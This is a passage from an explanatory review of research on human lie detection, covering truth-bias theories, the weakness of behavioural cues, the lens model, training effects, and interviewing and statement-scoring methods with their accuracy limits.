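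An experiment with algorithmic advice fits this explanation, but it also fits others. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts with verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially when it was an accusation of lying. The researchers suggest that the social consequences of accusing someone may help explain this, but they also found that participants overestimated their own ability.

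#### An informed guess

Psychologist Chris Street thinks people tend to believe others because that is usually a good guess. His Adaptive Lie Detector (ALIED) account (Street, 2015) distinguishes evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or a known motive, from general knowledge of the setting, such as how often people there lie. People use the evidence about the statement when it is strong. When it is weak, as a stranger's behavior usually is, they rely more on what they know about the setting.

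Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why this makes sense:

odds of a lie after judging = odds of a lie beforehand × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is the rate at which lies give that impression divided by the rate at which truths do. Laboratory judges call 47.6 percent of lies and 38.7 percent of truths lies, so a "lie" verdict has a strength of 47.6 / 38.7, or 1.23. If one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the odds of a lie only from 1:9 to 1.23:9, which is the 12 percent in the table, so a judge who knew this would still believe the sender.

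On this view, the bias should shrink when people don't have to guess and reverse when they expect lies. Street reports that giving judges the option to answer "unsure" reduced the truth bias, and in some work removed it. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to judge statements as lies. Readers of news headlines also lean towards doubt. However, Street's account does not explain how people combine several pieces of evidence about the same statement. In one study that Street discusses, judges were almost perfectly accurate when they knew the sender's incentives, which revealed for certain whether the sender was lying. When they also saw the sender's behavior, they gave it some weight and their accuracy fell to just under 80 percent.

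#### Belief as part of understanding

The Spinozan account, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert named after the philosopher Spinoza, makes the strongest claim, that understanding a statement means accepting it. People can reject the statement only in a second step, which takes effort. On this account, warning people in advance doesn't help, because they have to understand the statement they were warned about before they can reject it. This would explain why people believe claims they have no reason to believe, and why a distracted person may go on believing a falsehood they would otherwise have rejected. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, lists Gilbert's model among the theory's sources, but in truth-default theory a trigger can end the default.

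A final verdict of "false" doesn't refute the Spinozan account, because the judge may have believed the statement for an instant first. But if disbelief takes an extra step, it should be slower, and people doing a second mental task should believe more. Street cites studies in which people disbelieved as quickly as they believed. In another study, suspicious judges made 7.4 percent more lie judgments under heavy mental load than under light load, the opposite of the prediction, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nadarevic and Erdfelder argue that the evidence for the Spinozan account comes from situations in which people know nothing relevant and the statements tell them little. These findings count against automatic acceptance as a general rule, but not against a milder default that people can easily abandon.

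#### Evidence that separates Levine's view from Street's

Levine's and Street's accounts are harder to tell apart. If judges who can answer "unsure" stop showing a truth bias, Street can say they had been guessing, while Levine can say they remained suspicious instead of returning to the default. If police officers expect lies, Street treats that expectation as knowledge of the setting, while Levine can treat it as a trigger. Street objects that Levine's theory is hard to refute because its list of triggers is open-ended, so almost anything that leads to disbelief could count as one.

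Levine and Street disagree about what happens when people expect lies. Street predicts that the Park-Levine line should then reverse, with accuracy rising as lies become more common. Levine has manipulated suspicion since his first experiment, in 1990, and has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among highly suspicious judges. It would seriously undermine Street's prediction if judges kept believing people in a setting where they were sure most people lied. In their joint article, *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) agree that their theories make many of the same predictions about behavior. However, Street thinks people reach "lie" and "truth" verdicts in the same way, while Levine thinks only a "lie" verdict needs a trigger.

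### Whether truth bias is a mistake

A rough calculation from the laboratory figures suggests that if judges countered truth bias by becoming more suspicious, they would wrongly doubt roughly nine more truths for each extra lie they caught when 10 percent of statements are lies. Suppose the average judge becomes suspicious enough to catch 70 percent of lies but gets no better at telling lies from truths. Under the signal detection model, that judge will believe only about 38 percent of truths. Among 1,000 statements with 100 lies, the judge will catch about 22 more lies than before and wrongly doubt about 207 more truths.

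Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each error does. If 10 percent of statements are lies, a statement that the average judge thinks is a lie is about seven times as likely to be true as false. One that the judge thinks is honest is about ten and a half times as likely to be true as false. Doubting only the statements that seem false is therefore best if believing a lie does between about seven and ten and a half times as much harm as doubting a truth. If it does less harm than that, it is better to believe every statement, and if it does more, it is better to doubt every statement.

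Most everyday statements fall well below the range. Believing a friend's invented excuse for being late usually does little harm, while accusing an honest friend may damage the friendship. Levine also argues, in his essay *When to believe lies*, that checking every piece of information would place an impossible burden on everyone and leave communication stuck in uncertainty.

This defense of trust is weaker when someone can profit from deception. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose their targets should choose the most trusting people, so a person known to believe everything may hear more lies than surveys typically suggest. They also describe a skilled liar who tells the truth about trivial matters to earn trust before a large deception. The base rate of lies in everyday conversation is a poor guide to whether a stranger who calls to ask for a bank transfer is lying.

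A person can doubt a request that seems to come from their bank without accusing anyone, by calling the bank back on its published number. The call takes a few minutes, while believing a false request could lose them their savings. The ratio of the two harms is far above ten and a half, so it makes sense to check every such request, including those that sound honest. Street gives similar advice to professionals who judge credibility. He considers truth bias a sensible guess, but he wants them to notice when they have no good evidence about a statement and to answer "unsure" until they have some.

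## The cues people use and the cues that separate lies from truths

Researchers have two explanations for why people do little better than guessing when they judge whether strangers are lying. The first is that judges rely on the wrong cues, such as averted eyes and restless hands, which liars may show no more often than honest people. If so, teaching judges the right cues should make them much more accurate. The second is that lies hardly differ from truths in anything a listener can observe. In that case, training will help little, and even an observer who used every cue perfectly would often be wrong.

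A cue is any observable feature of a sender or a statement that may accompany a falsehood, from a blink to the number of details in a story. Headlines, product reviews and machine-written texts have their own cues, but the dispute over whether people rely on the wrong cues or the cues themselves are weak concerns people speaking or writing about themselves.

### What people say they look for

In 2006, the Global Deception Research Team published a survey of beliefs about lying in 58 countries. In 51 of them, the most common belief was that a person's gaze gives a lie away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, note that people in other surveys also expect liars to fidget, shift their posture, speak in a higher voice and stumble over their words. These beliefs describe someone who is nervous and uncomfortable.

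Most of these surveys ask people which behaviors on a list go with lying. Others let people name the signs themselves, or ask judges in an experiment to explain a verdict they have just given. All of them depend on people knowing how they reach a judgment, which psychologists have long doubted. People form impressions of others partly automatically, and when asked for a reason, they may offer a common-sense theory that had little to do with their verdict. To find out which cues judges use, researchers therefore have to compare the verdicts with how the senders behaved.

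### What differs when people lie

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), the main attempt to find out how liars behave, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 studies. Many behaviors had only a weak link to lying or no visible link. On average, liars said somewhat less and told less convincing stories, with fewer details and a less logical structure. They made a worse impression and seemed more tense, with a higher voice and wider pupils. Their stories also contained fewer of the small imperfections found in ordinary accounts. Liars did not avert their eyes, blush or stutter noticeably more than people telling the truth.

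Even the better cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond convert the 2003 results into correlations from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a cue is equally common in truths and lies, and a negative value means that liars show less of it. The correlation between lying and the number of details is −0.20. If the numbers of details in truths and lies follow equally wide bell curves, a randomly chosen lie will contain fewer details than a randomly chosen truth about 61 percent of the time. Someone who judged statements by this cue alone, using the best threshold, would be right about 58 percent of the time.

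In practice, a listener who hears one statement doesn't know the threshold, because they can't tell how many details the honest version would have had. A talkative liar may give more details than an honest person of few words, and a holiday gives people more to talk about than a dental appointment. Levine regards the number of details as probably the best-documented cue, but he calls it false advertising to promise that such cues will make people better lie detectors.

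Some prominent philosophers who study when it is reasonable to believe what other people tell us have assumed that liars give themselves away through signs a listener can notice on the spot. Graham argues in *Deception detection research* that experiments have refuted this assumption. If he is right, watching for such signs can't be what justifies believing a stranger.

### The lens model

Hartwig and Charles Bond wanted to measure how much of judges' inaccuracy comes from using the wrong cues and how much comes from the cues being weak. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s for judgments about things people can't observe directly. A doctor, for example, has to infer cancer from symptoms that each accompany the disease only some of the time. Similarly, a judge can't see whether a sender is lying and has to infer it from cues.

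A cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its utilization is its correlation with being judged a liar. Hartwig and Bond estimated validity from the data behind the 2003 analysis and utilization from 128 documents written between 1964 and 2010, in which 18,837 judges assessed 4,638 senders. The table shows some of the 66 cues they examined. A negative number means that more of the cue goes with telling the truth (validity) or with being believed (utilization).

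| Cue | Validity | Senders behind the validity figure | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | 883 | −0.37 |
| Plausible story | −0.11 | 395 | −0.47 |
| Cooperative manner | −0.32 | 222 | −0.41 |
| Uncertain-sounding voice | 0.14 | 329 | 0.43 |
| High-pitched voice | 0.14 | 294 | 0.07 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | 1,491 | −0.15 |
| Averted gaze | 0.05 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Competent impression | −0.02 | 90 | −0.59 |

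Judges are right to distrust a story with few details, but they give this cue more weight than it deserves. Eye contact did not separate lies from truths in a fairly large sample, and judges give it only a little weight. Averted gaze affects their verdicts more than it should, though less than many other cues do. The typical cue in the collection has a utilization of 0.25 in absolute value, so averted gaze, the cue people name first in most countries, has only about an average effect on their verdicts. People seem to rely on averted gaze less than they think.

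Judges also make some clear errors. They are more likely to distrust people who seem incompetent than people with almost any other trait, although liars and truth-tellers seemed about equally competent in the three small samples that tested this. They also hardly use voice pitch, which helps somewhat to separate lies from truths.

### Why the weakness of cues limits accuracy most

Lies may show in several cues at once, and judges may weigh several cues together. To allow for this, the lens model combines all the cues that researchers measured in a study. Hartwig and Bond summarize the result in an equation:

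accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between judges' decisions and the truth. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right.

The predictability of lying is how well the cues, taken together, distinguish lies from truths. Researchers who know which statements are lies measure it by using multiple regression to find the weighted combination of cues that best predicts them. Across 59 groups of senders, the correlation between these predictions and the truth averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean the cues predicted every lie and truth correctly.

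Researchers measure the predictability of judgments by using the same method to predict which senders the judges will call liars. The correlation between predicted and actual judgments averaged 0.63 over 30 groups. It falls below 1 when judges apply the cues inconsistently or respond to something nobody measured.

The match compares predictions based on how judges weigh the cues with predictions from the best formula for finding lies. It is 1 when judges weigh the cues in the same proportions as the formula, 0 when the two sets of predictions are unrelated, and −1 when judges read every cue backwards. Hartwig and Bond's estimate of 0.93 implies that judges weigh the cues almost as the formula does. The match would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

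Because the three quantities multiply, the smallest one limits accuracy most. Hartwig and Bond compare their figures with a summary of 249 lens model studies of other judgments, such as medical and personnel decisions. In those studies, cues were much better at predicting both the outcome (0.80, compared with 0.36 for deception) and people's judgments (0.81, compared with 0.63). The table shows how accuracy would change if one quantity improved and the other two stayed the same.

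| Change | Accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges weigh the cues perfectly (match of 1) | 0.23 |
| Judgments are as predictable as in other fields (0.81) | 0.27 |
| Lying is as predictable as outcomes in other fields (0.80) | 0.47 |

On these figures, judges would gain almost no accuracy by weighing the cues perfectly, but their accuracy would more than double if lies were more revealing. Hartwig and Bond therefore attribute inaccuracy mainly to weak cues.

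### Evidence that judges mostly use the right cues

For the 57 cues that researchers had studied in both ways, Hartwig and Bond also compared validity (how strongly a cue is associated with lying) with utilization (how strongly it is associated with judges' suspicion). The two had a correlation of 0.59 across the cues, so cues that go with lying also tend to make judges suspicious. But utilization was larger on average, at 0.25 against 0.09 for validity. For 22 cues the gap was larger than chance would explain, and each time judges reacted to the cue more strongly than its validity justified.

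Most of these gaps reflect judges' general tendency to overreact to cues. Once Hartwig and Bond scaled down all the utilization figures to remove this tendency, only arm movements still showed a significant gap. Judges took them as a sign of lying (0.37), while liars moved their arms slightly less than truth-tellers (−0.19), though the latter figure comes from only 52 senders.

Validity and utilization usually came from different studies, with different senders and topics, so Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison within 25 groups of senders for whom researchers had measured both. The average correlation between the two was higher than in the first comparison, at 0.72, but correlations in individual groups ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were more accurate in the groups where the two matched more closely, as the model predicts.

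Hartwig and Bond suggest that people learn roughly the right cues from a lifetime of hearing mostly honest accounts and occasionally discovering a lie, but can't put those cues into words. They cite a study consistent with this idea, in which partners in close relationships could not reliably say whether a statement was a lie, yet reported feeling more suspicious during lies than during truths.

One weakness of this evidence is that many of the strongest cues, such as plausibility and competence, are overall impressions, which researchers measured by asking other people to rate the sender. A rater who finds a story implausible and a judge who calls it a lie may be having the same reaction to it. If so, the strong link between plausibility ratings and judgments of lying is weak evidence of how judges decide.

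People also tend to distrust someone who shows all the signs of the stereotypical nervous liar at once. In 12 groups, some senders acted out the nonverbal behavior that people expect of liars, and judges tended to think them deceptive (a correlation of 0.38). Averted eyes alone may have a modest effect, but people may well disbelieve someone who looks away, fidgets and hesitates, whether or not that person is lying. Hartwig and Bond's claim that people "rarely rely on the wrong cues" is therefore too strong, though they have good evidence that wrong cues are not the main reason for judges' low accuracy.

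### How certain the match is

Hartwig and Bond inferred the match of 0.93 rather than measuring it, because few studies report the numbers needed to calculate it. They divided accuracy by the product of the other two quantities, 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93, so any error in those three numbers affects the match.

The division also assumes that the cues researchers measured account for all of the judges' accuracy. Suppose some liars have a slight tremor in their voice that nobody recorded, and judges react to it. Judges would then be partly right for a reason outside the formula, and some of the 0.21 would not come from the measured cues. The full lens model equation has an extra term for this:

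accuracy = (L × J × match) + C × √(1 − L²) × √(1 − J²)

L is the predictability of lying, J is the predictability of judgments, and C is the correlation between the parts of lying and judgments that the cues do not predict. Hartwig and Bond found no study of lie detection that reported C. In 204 lens model studies of other judgments, C probably averaged between 0.02 and 0.06. With those values, the match falls to between 0.86 and 0.73. If judges of lies pick up more unrecorded signs than other judges do, the match is lower still.

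The figure for accuracy is uncertain too. Hartwig and Bond took a correlation of 0.21 from the 2006 collection, but that would normally mean about 58 percent correct, not 54. The number is close to the "medium" effect of 0.40 converted to a correlation, and that effect overstates the reliability of a single verdict. An average judge believes 61 percent of truths and 52 percent of lies, so their yes-or-no verdicts correlate with the truth at only about 0.09. The best value for the equation is probably higher than 0.09, because the studies relate cues to the verdicts of many judges on each sender, and averaging removes much of the randomness in individual verdicts. If it were 0.15, for example, the match would be 0.66.

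If the match were 0.66, judges could use the cues better, but the gain would still be small. With the same consistency, they could not exceed an accuracy of about 0.23 from the measured cues (0.36 × 0.63), whatever the match. The equation supports the view that weak cues set a low limit on accuracy much more than the view that judges are already almost at that limit.

### Whether even the weak cues are real

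A ceiling calculated from published cues will be too high if the published figures exaggerate how strong the cues are. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) argues that many of these figures are exaggerated. He uses data from cue research and computer simulations to show how selective publication, small studies and few estimates per cue can greatly inflate a cue's apparent strength.

Suppose liars pause slightly longer than honest people, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a researcher compares 30 liars with 30 truth-tellers. In a study of this size, a measured difference must be about half a standard deviation or more to be statistically significant. About 6 in 100 such studies would find one that large by luck, and all of them would report an effect at least five times its true size. About one in seven of those would report that liars pause for less time than honest people. If journals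 publish mainly significant results, readers will find a few studies reporting large differences in pauses and never learn about the rest.

Luke's criticism applies most clearly to cues that few studies have examined. Indifference is among the strongest signs of lying in Hartwig and Bond's list, with a validity of 0.45, but that figure comes from only 100 senders. Researchers studied eye contact in 1,491 senders and found no link to lying. A cue may therefore look strong only because it has had little testing.

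Combining cues could overcome the weakness of each one. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) covers 144 groups of senders, with 26,866 statements in total, in which researchers had predicted lies from two or more cues. The average correlation between the predictions and actual lying was 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the best single cue in each group. Across these groups, predictions based on more cues were no better than those based on fewer.

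These correlations overstate how well the cues would separate lies from truths in new statements. The researchers knew which statements were lies and chose the weights that fitted those statements best, so some of the fit comes from accidents of the sample, a problem called overfitting. Hartwig and Bond corrected for it with a formula and estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 for new statements, or about 68 percent correct. This is higher than the 0.36 in their earlier equation. If 0.42 is right, lies are somewhat easier to detect than they had thought, and the match falls to 0.79.

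Hartwig and Bond's correction estimates how well a set of weights should work on new statements of the same kind, but few researchers have tested their weights on such statements. Levine complains that cue research contains much overfitting and "p-hacking", which means running many analyses and reporting the statistically significant ones, but little testing on fresh data. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes one such test. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke studies people who appeal to the public for help in finding a missing relative, some of whom turn out to have killed that relative. In her earlier cases, a combination of facial expressions, word counts and tentative phrases such as "maybe" had identified the honest appeals with 90 percent accuracy. The combination did not work on new cases.

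In Hartwig and Bond's 2014 collection, lies were as predictable in unpublished studies as in published ones, which makes it less likely that journals' preference for impressive results produced the 68 percent figure. The comparison can't rule out selective reporting, because researchers can try several sets of cues and report only one whether or not the work is published.

Lies and truths seem to differ in some ways, since people could not average 54 percent accuracy over thousands of judgments if the two sounded exactly alike. This doesn't show that any particular cue works for most liars. If Levine is right that a few transparent liars account for the small advantage over guessing, those liars could also produce many of the weak cues.

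### Why senders reveal so little

Liars and honest people both want to be believed and try to make a good impression, so much of their behaviour is the same. Most people have also had some practice at lying. In the laboratory, nobody asks difficult questions or checks the facts afterwards, so a liar has to do little more than tell a short, plausible story.

Self-reported good liars in the survey most often said that they embedded their lies in truthful information. Someone who spent Saturday at a friend's house and then broke into a garage can describe the visit in full and leave out the break-in. The story is detailed because most of it happened. Judges who look for missing details will find few, and researchers who count details will find almost as many as in an honest account.

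A partly true story can be convincing. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all participants touched a briefcase, and some also stole a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, both the thieves and the innocent participants gave explanations such as having moved it while looking for something. Listeners could not tell the thieves' explanations from the honest ones.

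High stakes may not make lies easier to detect, although critics of laboratory research expect them to. DePaulo and colleagues found some support for the critics, as cues were more pronounced when senders had a reason to succeed, especially when success affected how they saw themselves rather than earning them money. But Hartwig and Bond's 2014 analysis found that combined cues predicted highly motivated lies (0.55) about as well as lies told without special motivation (0.54). It included only 16 groups of highly motivated senders, most of whom were covering up crimes.

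Hartwig and Bond offer a possible explanation for their result. An innocent suspect in a police interview also has much to lose and may be as frightened as a guilty one. If the situation affects both in the same way, a frightened voice is weak evidence of lying. Individual cues might still change with the stakes, as the 2003 analysis suggests, without making lies easier to detect overall.

Some honest people look dishonest whatever the situation, because judges respond to lasting traits as well as to behavior. People with childlike faces are more likely to be believed (a correlation of −0.37 between having such a face and being judged deceptive, across 1,441 senders), although the shape of a face is the same during a truth and a lie. A person who always speaks hesitantly may also seem uncertain when telling the truth. A stranger can't tell whether hesitation comes from lying or is normal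 for the speaker, which may be why judges do slightly better when they have observed the sender before.

Cues are therefore weak partly because of how people behave when nobody challenges them, and they may not be equally weak everywhere. The thieves in the briefcase experiment were easier to detect when interviewers asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase before mentioning the fingerprints. Many then denied having been near it, which the interviewers knew was false.

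## Training and questioning methods meant to raise accuracy

The cues that senders show unprompted are weak, so judges are unlikely to become much more accurate by trying harder. Researchers have instead tried teaching judges which cues to look for, telling them to rely on one good cue and ignore the rest, and questioning senders in ways that make lies differ more from truths.

### Teaching judges what to look for

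In a typical training experiment, some judges get about half an hour of instruction, others get none, and both groups then judge about 20 statements. A meta-analysis of 30 such experiments, with 3,614 participants, most of them students, found that trained judges scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than untrained ones. On a 20-statement test, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the gain is roughly 4 points, from 54 to 58 percent correct.

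The size of the gain depended on what the judges learned. The last column of the table uses the same rough conversion.

| Content of the training | Experiments | Gain (standard deviations) | Approximate gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 | 2 |
| How the sender looks and sounds | 10 | 0.28 | 3 |
| A mixture | 9 | 0.34 | 4 |
| What the sender says | 7 | 0.65 | 7 |

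Judges improved most when they learned to examine the content of a statement, such as its logical structure, its details and whether the sender admits to forgetting something. Some programs about appearance and voice taught judges to treat an increase in a behavior as a sign of lying, although liars show that behavior less often. Feedback probably did little because judges learned from it that they had made a mistake but not which cue had misled them.

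Eleven of the experiments scored truths and lies separately. Training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06, and the gain on truths was not statistically significant. On a test with ten lies and ten truths, a typical judge would go from catching about 48 percent of lies to about 54 percent, while still believing about 62 percent of truths. Training that only made judges more suspicious would have lowered their accuracy on truths, so these judges did become better at telling lies from truths. The typical judge's d', a measure of this ability, would rise from about 0.2 to about 0.4, and the judge would become slightly less inclined to believe statements.

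Judges mostly improved at whatever they had been taught to recognize. Programs about signs of lying raised accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths unchanged. Programs about signs of truthfulness raised accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations and on lies by 0.25. The truthfulness programs all taught verbal content, so the experiments can't show whether the focus on truthfulness or the verbal content made the difference. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found a similar pattern among 246 untrained people: those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements slightly more credible but did not rate lies less credible.

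Training probably helps less in practice than the average gain suggests. Unpublished experiments found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 in published ones. Sessions of 20 minutes or less produced no gain, and results of single experiments ranged from a clear loss to a gain of 1.4. Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin reported in 2002 that training and police experience made people more likely to call statements lies but no better at telling lies from truths. Even the average gain would change little where lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, about 14 percent of a trained judge's accusations will be correct, compared with 12 percent of an untrained judge's.

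### Judging by detail alone

Training often gives judges a long list of cues to combine. A US program that cost 900 million dollars taught airport security staff to watch passengers for 92 cues. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed that judges instead rate how detailed a statement is and ignore everything else. They chose detail because it is one of the few cues supported by good evidence.

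They first tested the idea on alibis. Students wrote accounts of what they had done on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Some had gone about their normal business, while others had staged the theft of an exam and made up an innocent account. Participants each read 16 of these statements. One group rated how truthful each statement was, from −100 to +100, using any cue they liked. Another group rated only how detailed it was, without knowing that some statements were lies. The unguided group gave truths an average rating of 27 and lies 25, a difference that chance could explain. The detail group's averages were 37 for truths and 15 for lies.

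To turn the ratings into verdicts, the researchers averaged all the ratings of each statement and found the cut-off that best separated truths from lies in one study. They then applied that cut-off to the ratings from a second study. This classified 65 to 67 percent of the statements correctly when judges rated detail, and 50 to 52 percent when their ratings were unguided. Each verdict combined the ratings of about ten or more people, which makes it more stable than one person's judgment. The second study had new judges but used the same 64 statements, so the researchers did not test the cut-off on new statements.

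Verschuere and colleagues also tested a rule for individual judges, who rated a statement's detail from 0 to 10 and believed it if it scored at least 6. Four interviewers applied the rule on the spot to 44 people and were right 79 percent of the time. With so few interviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 89 percent. In two larger experiments, people who judged by detail alone were right 59 and 66 percent of the time, compared with 54 and 59 percent for people who considered four cues, including detail.

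The rule can work only if honest statements contain more detail than lies, and in some of these experiments the difference was unusually large. For one experiment, trained coders had counted an average of 38 details in honest transcripts and 26 in false ones, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. With that gap, anyone who counted details and used the best cut-off would be right about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent at the cue's average strength across studies. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that their liars lied on instruction and that their honest senders were willing and able to describe a recent event in detail. The rule would probably misjudge someone with an honest but vague memory of an evening two years ago.

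Other researchers have reproduced only part of the result. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison between one cue and four with 549 new participants. Judges who rated detail and followed an explicit cut-off were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for judges who used four cues and 62.4 percent for judges who rated detail without a cut-off. The advantage of using a single cue shrank from 7 points in the original study to 3 with the explicit cut-off, and disappeared without it. All three groups did much better than the usual 54 percent, but they all had guidance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the guidance and how much from the statements.

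Watching the sender may also distract judges from the rule. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies with 109, 88 and 144 participants. In each study, judges who used the detail rule were more accurate than unguided judges, and they did as well with video as with text. But people wrongly expect liars to look away and honest senders to keep eye contact, and when senders did the reverse, even judges who used the rule were affected. Verschuere also took part in this research, so it is not an independent test of his idea.

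### Questions that make lying harder

Training and the detail rule are both ways to judge whatever statement the sender gives, but interviewers can also try to change what the sender says. *Outsmarting the Liars*, an early article on this approach, argues that interviewers should ask questions that bring out cues instead of waiting for them to appear.

#### Cognitive load

A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and hide the truth, which usually takes more mental effort than remembering. Some interview methods add to this effort, or cognitive load, in the hope that a liar will run out of mental capacity before an honest person would. For example, an interviewer might ask a suspect to describe the evening in reverse order, from arriving home back to leaving work. A liar then has to rearrange an invented story instead of working back through memories.

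Interviewers can also ask questions that the liar has not prepared for. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes an experiment in which pairs of people claimed to have had lunch together, though only some of them had. All the pairs had time to prepare. The interviewer then asked each person about small details, such as who arrived first and who sat closest to the door. Pairs who had eaten together could usually remember, but liars who had agreed only on the main story had to guess separately, and their answers often conflicted.

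The evidence that extra mental effort hinders liars more than honest people is mixed. In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues pooled 21 studies of how quickly people answer questions. People told the truth faster than they lied, but an additional mental task did not widen the gap. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports that asking people to describe their plans in reverse order did not make lies easier to detect. This may be because an honest person has no memory of a future event to work back through.

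#### Strategic use of evidence

An interviewer who already has evidence can hold it back and let the suspect speak first. Vrij et al. (2026) give the example of a shoplifting suspect whom a security camera recorded in the shop at the time of the theft. The suspect describes the whole day without mentioning the shop. If the interviewer then asks where else the suspect went and the suspect says nowhere, the recording contradicts the story. An innocent customer has less reason to hide the visit. In the experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, the thieves who denied having been near the briefcase also contradicted evidence that the interviewer had held back.

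This method depends much less on the sender's manner, because the interviewer compares the statement with a known fact. It can still lead to mistakes. As Vrij et al. point out, an honest person may forget a brief visit to a shop. A guilty person may also admit the visit and deny only the theft.

#### Verifiable details

Liars need details to sound convincing, but details that others can check could expose them. According to *The verifiability approach*, they therefore prefer details that nobody can check. A man who says he spent the afternoon reading under a tree may describe the light and the birdsong at length. If he also says that he bought coffee by card at 3:10 and met a named colleague, the police can check the payment and call the colleague. Interviewers using this method count the checkable details in a statement.

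*Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021), a meta-analysis, partly supports this account. It found that honest people gave more verifiable details than liars, but found no evidence that liars gave more unverifiable ones. The difference in verifiable details was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when senders had an incentive to appear credible. Real suspects have such an incentive, so experiments without one probably overstate how well the method would work in police interviews.

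### Scoring a written statement

Other methods leave the judgment to a trained coder who reads a transcript. The best known is Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which psychologists developed from the idea that statements based on real experience differ in quality from invented ones. Coders check a statement for 19 features, including a logical structure, many details, reported conversations, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. The more of these it contains, the more credible it seems. Expert witnesses in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands use the method to assess allegations of child sexual abuse.

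Reality Monitoring grew out of research on how people distinguish their memories of real events from their memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, and memories of imagined events more reasoning, such as "I must have been tired". Coders look for the same differences in other people's statements. A woman who says the corridor smelled of paint and a door banged behind her would score higher than one who explains why she must have taken the corridor.

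Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) collect pooled accuracy figures for these methods in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring reach about 70 percent, and interviews that impose cognitive load reach 71 percent, compared with 56 percent for standard interviews. Counting verifiable details reaches 59.7 percent. Loconte and colleagues suspect a common ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, since computer classifiers also fall in that range.

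These figures do not all measure the same thing. The 59.7 percent is the accuracy the cue could give with the best cut-off and equal numbers of truths and lies, calculated from the average gap between the two of 0.49 standard deviations. An interviewer who doesn't know the best cut-off will do worse.

Even a method with a true accuracy of 70 percent would misclassify many honest people as liars when few people are lying. If it classified 70 percent of both truths and lies correctly and 100 of 1,000 people were lying, it would correctly identify 70 liars and misclassify 270 honest people.

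### Whether the accuracy figures are too high

Critics of the figures mainly object that many studies test a scoring formula on the same statements the researchers used to derive it, and that some reviews mix results for formulas with results for people.

A lie-detection formula looks more accurate than it is when tested on the same statements used to build it. This is because of overfitting, which is worse with many criteria and few statements. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81 percent of papers from 2010 to 2017 that reported accuracy had tested formulas this way. In their simulations, a formula built from 19 criteria unrelated to lying appeared to be up to 84 percent accurate with 40 statements. When the cues were weak but real, the procedure overstated accuracy by an average of 12 points for samples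 of 40 to 240 statements, the usual range in this research. A reported 70 percent would therefore fall to about 58, though Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying this average correction to any particular study.

Researchers can avoid the problem without collecting new statements by using leave-one-out cross-validation. They derive the weights from every statement except one, use them to classify that one, and repeat the process for each statement. Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to data on Scientific Content Analysis, a method taught to the FBI and other US agencies. Its accuracy appeared to be 61.5 percent under the usual procedure, significantly better than chance, but was 51.3 percent with cross-validation, no better than guessing.

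The other objection concerns the comparison of 71 and 56 percent accuracy for cognitive load, which comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Aldert Vrij, Ronald Fisher and Hartmut Blank. The research center CREST includes the paper's summary on its page *Hartmund Blank*. Fourteen of the studies directly compared the method with standard interviews. Interviews using the method reached 67 percent accuracy on truths and 67 percent on lies, yet 71 percent overall. An overall figure higher than both of its parts suggests that the three averages come from different sets of studies.

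Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2017), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalyzed the data and argued that the approach's advantage over standard interviews was much smaller than first reported. They objected that the original analysis had combined studies in which people judged statements with studies in which a statistical formula classified them. They also found that accuracy in the comparison groups was unusually low and that the most favorable results came from the least reliable data. The 56 percent accuracy for standard interviews is normal for human judges but low for formulas, which Hartwig and Bond estimated could reach about 68 percent using several cues.

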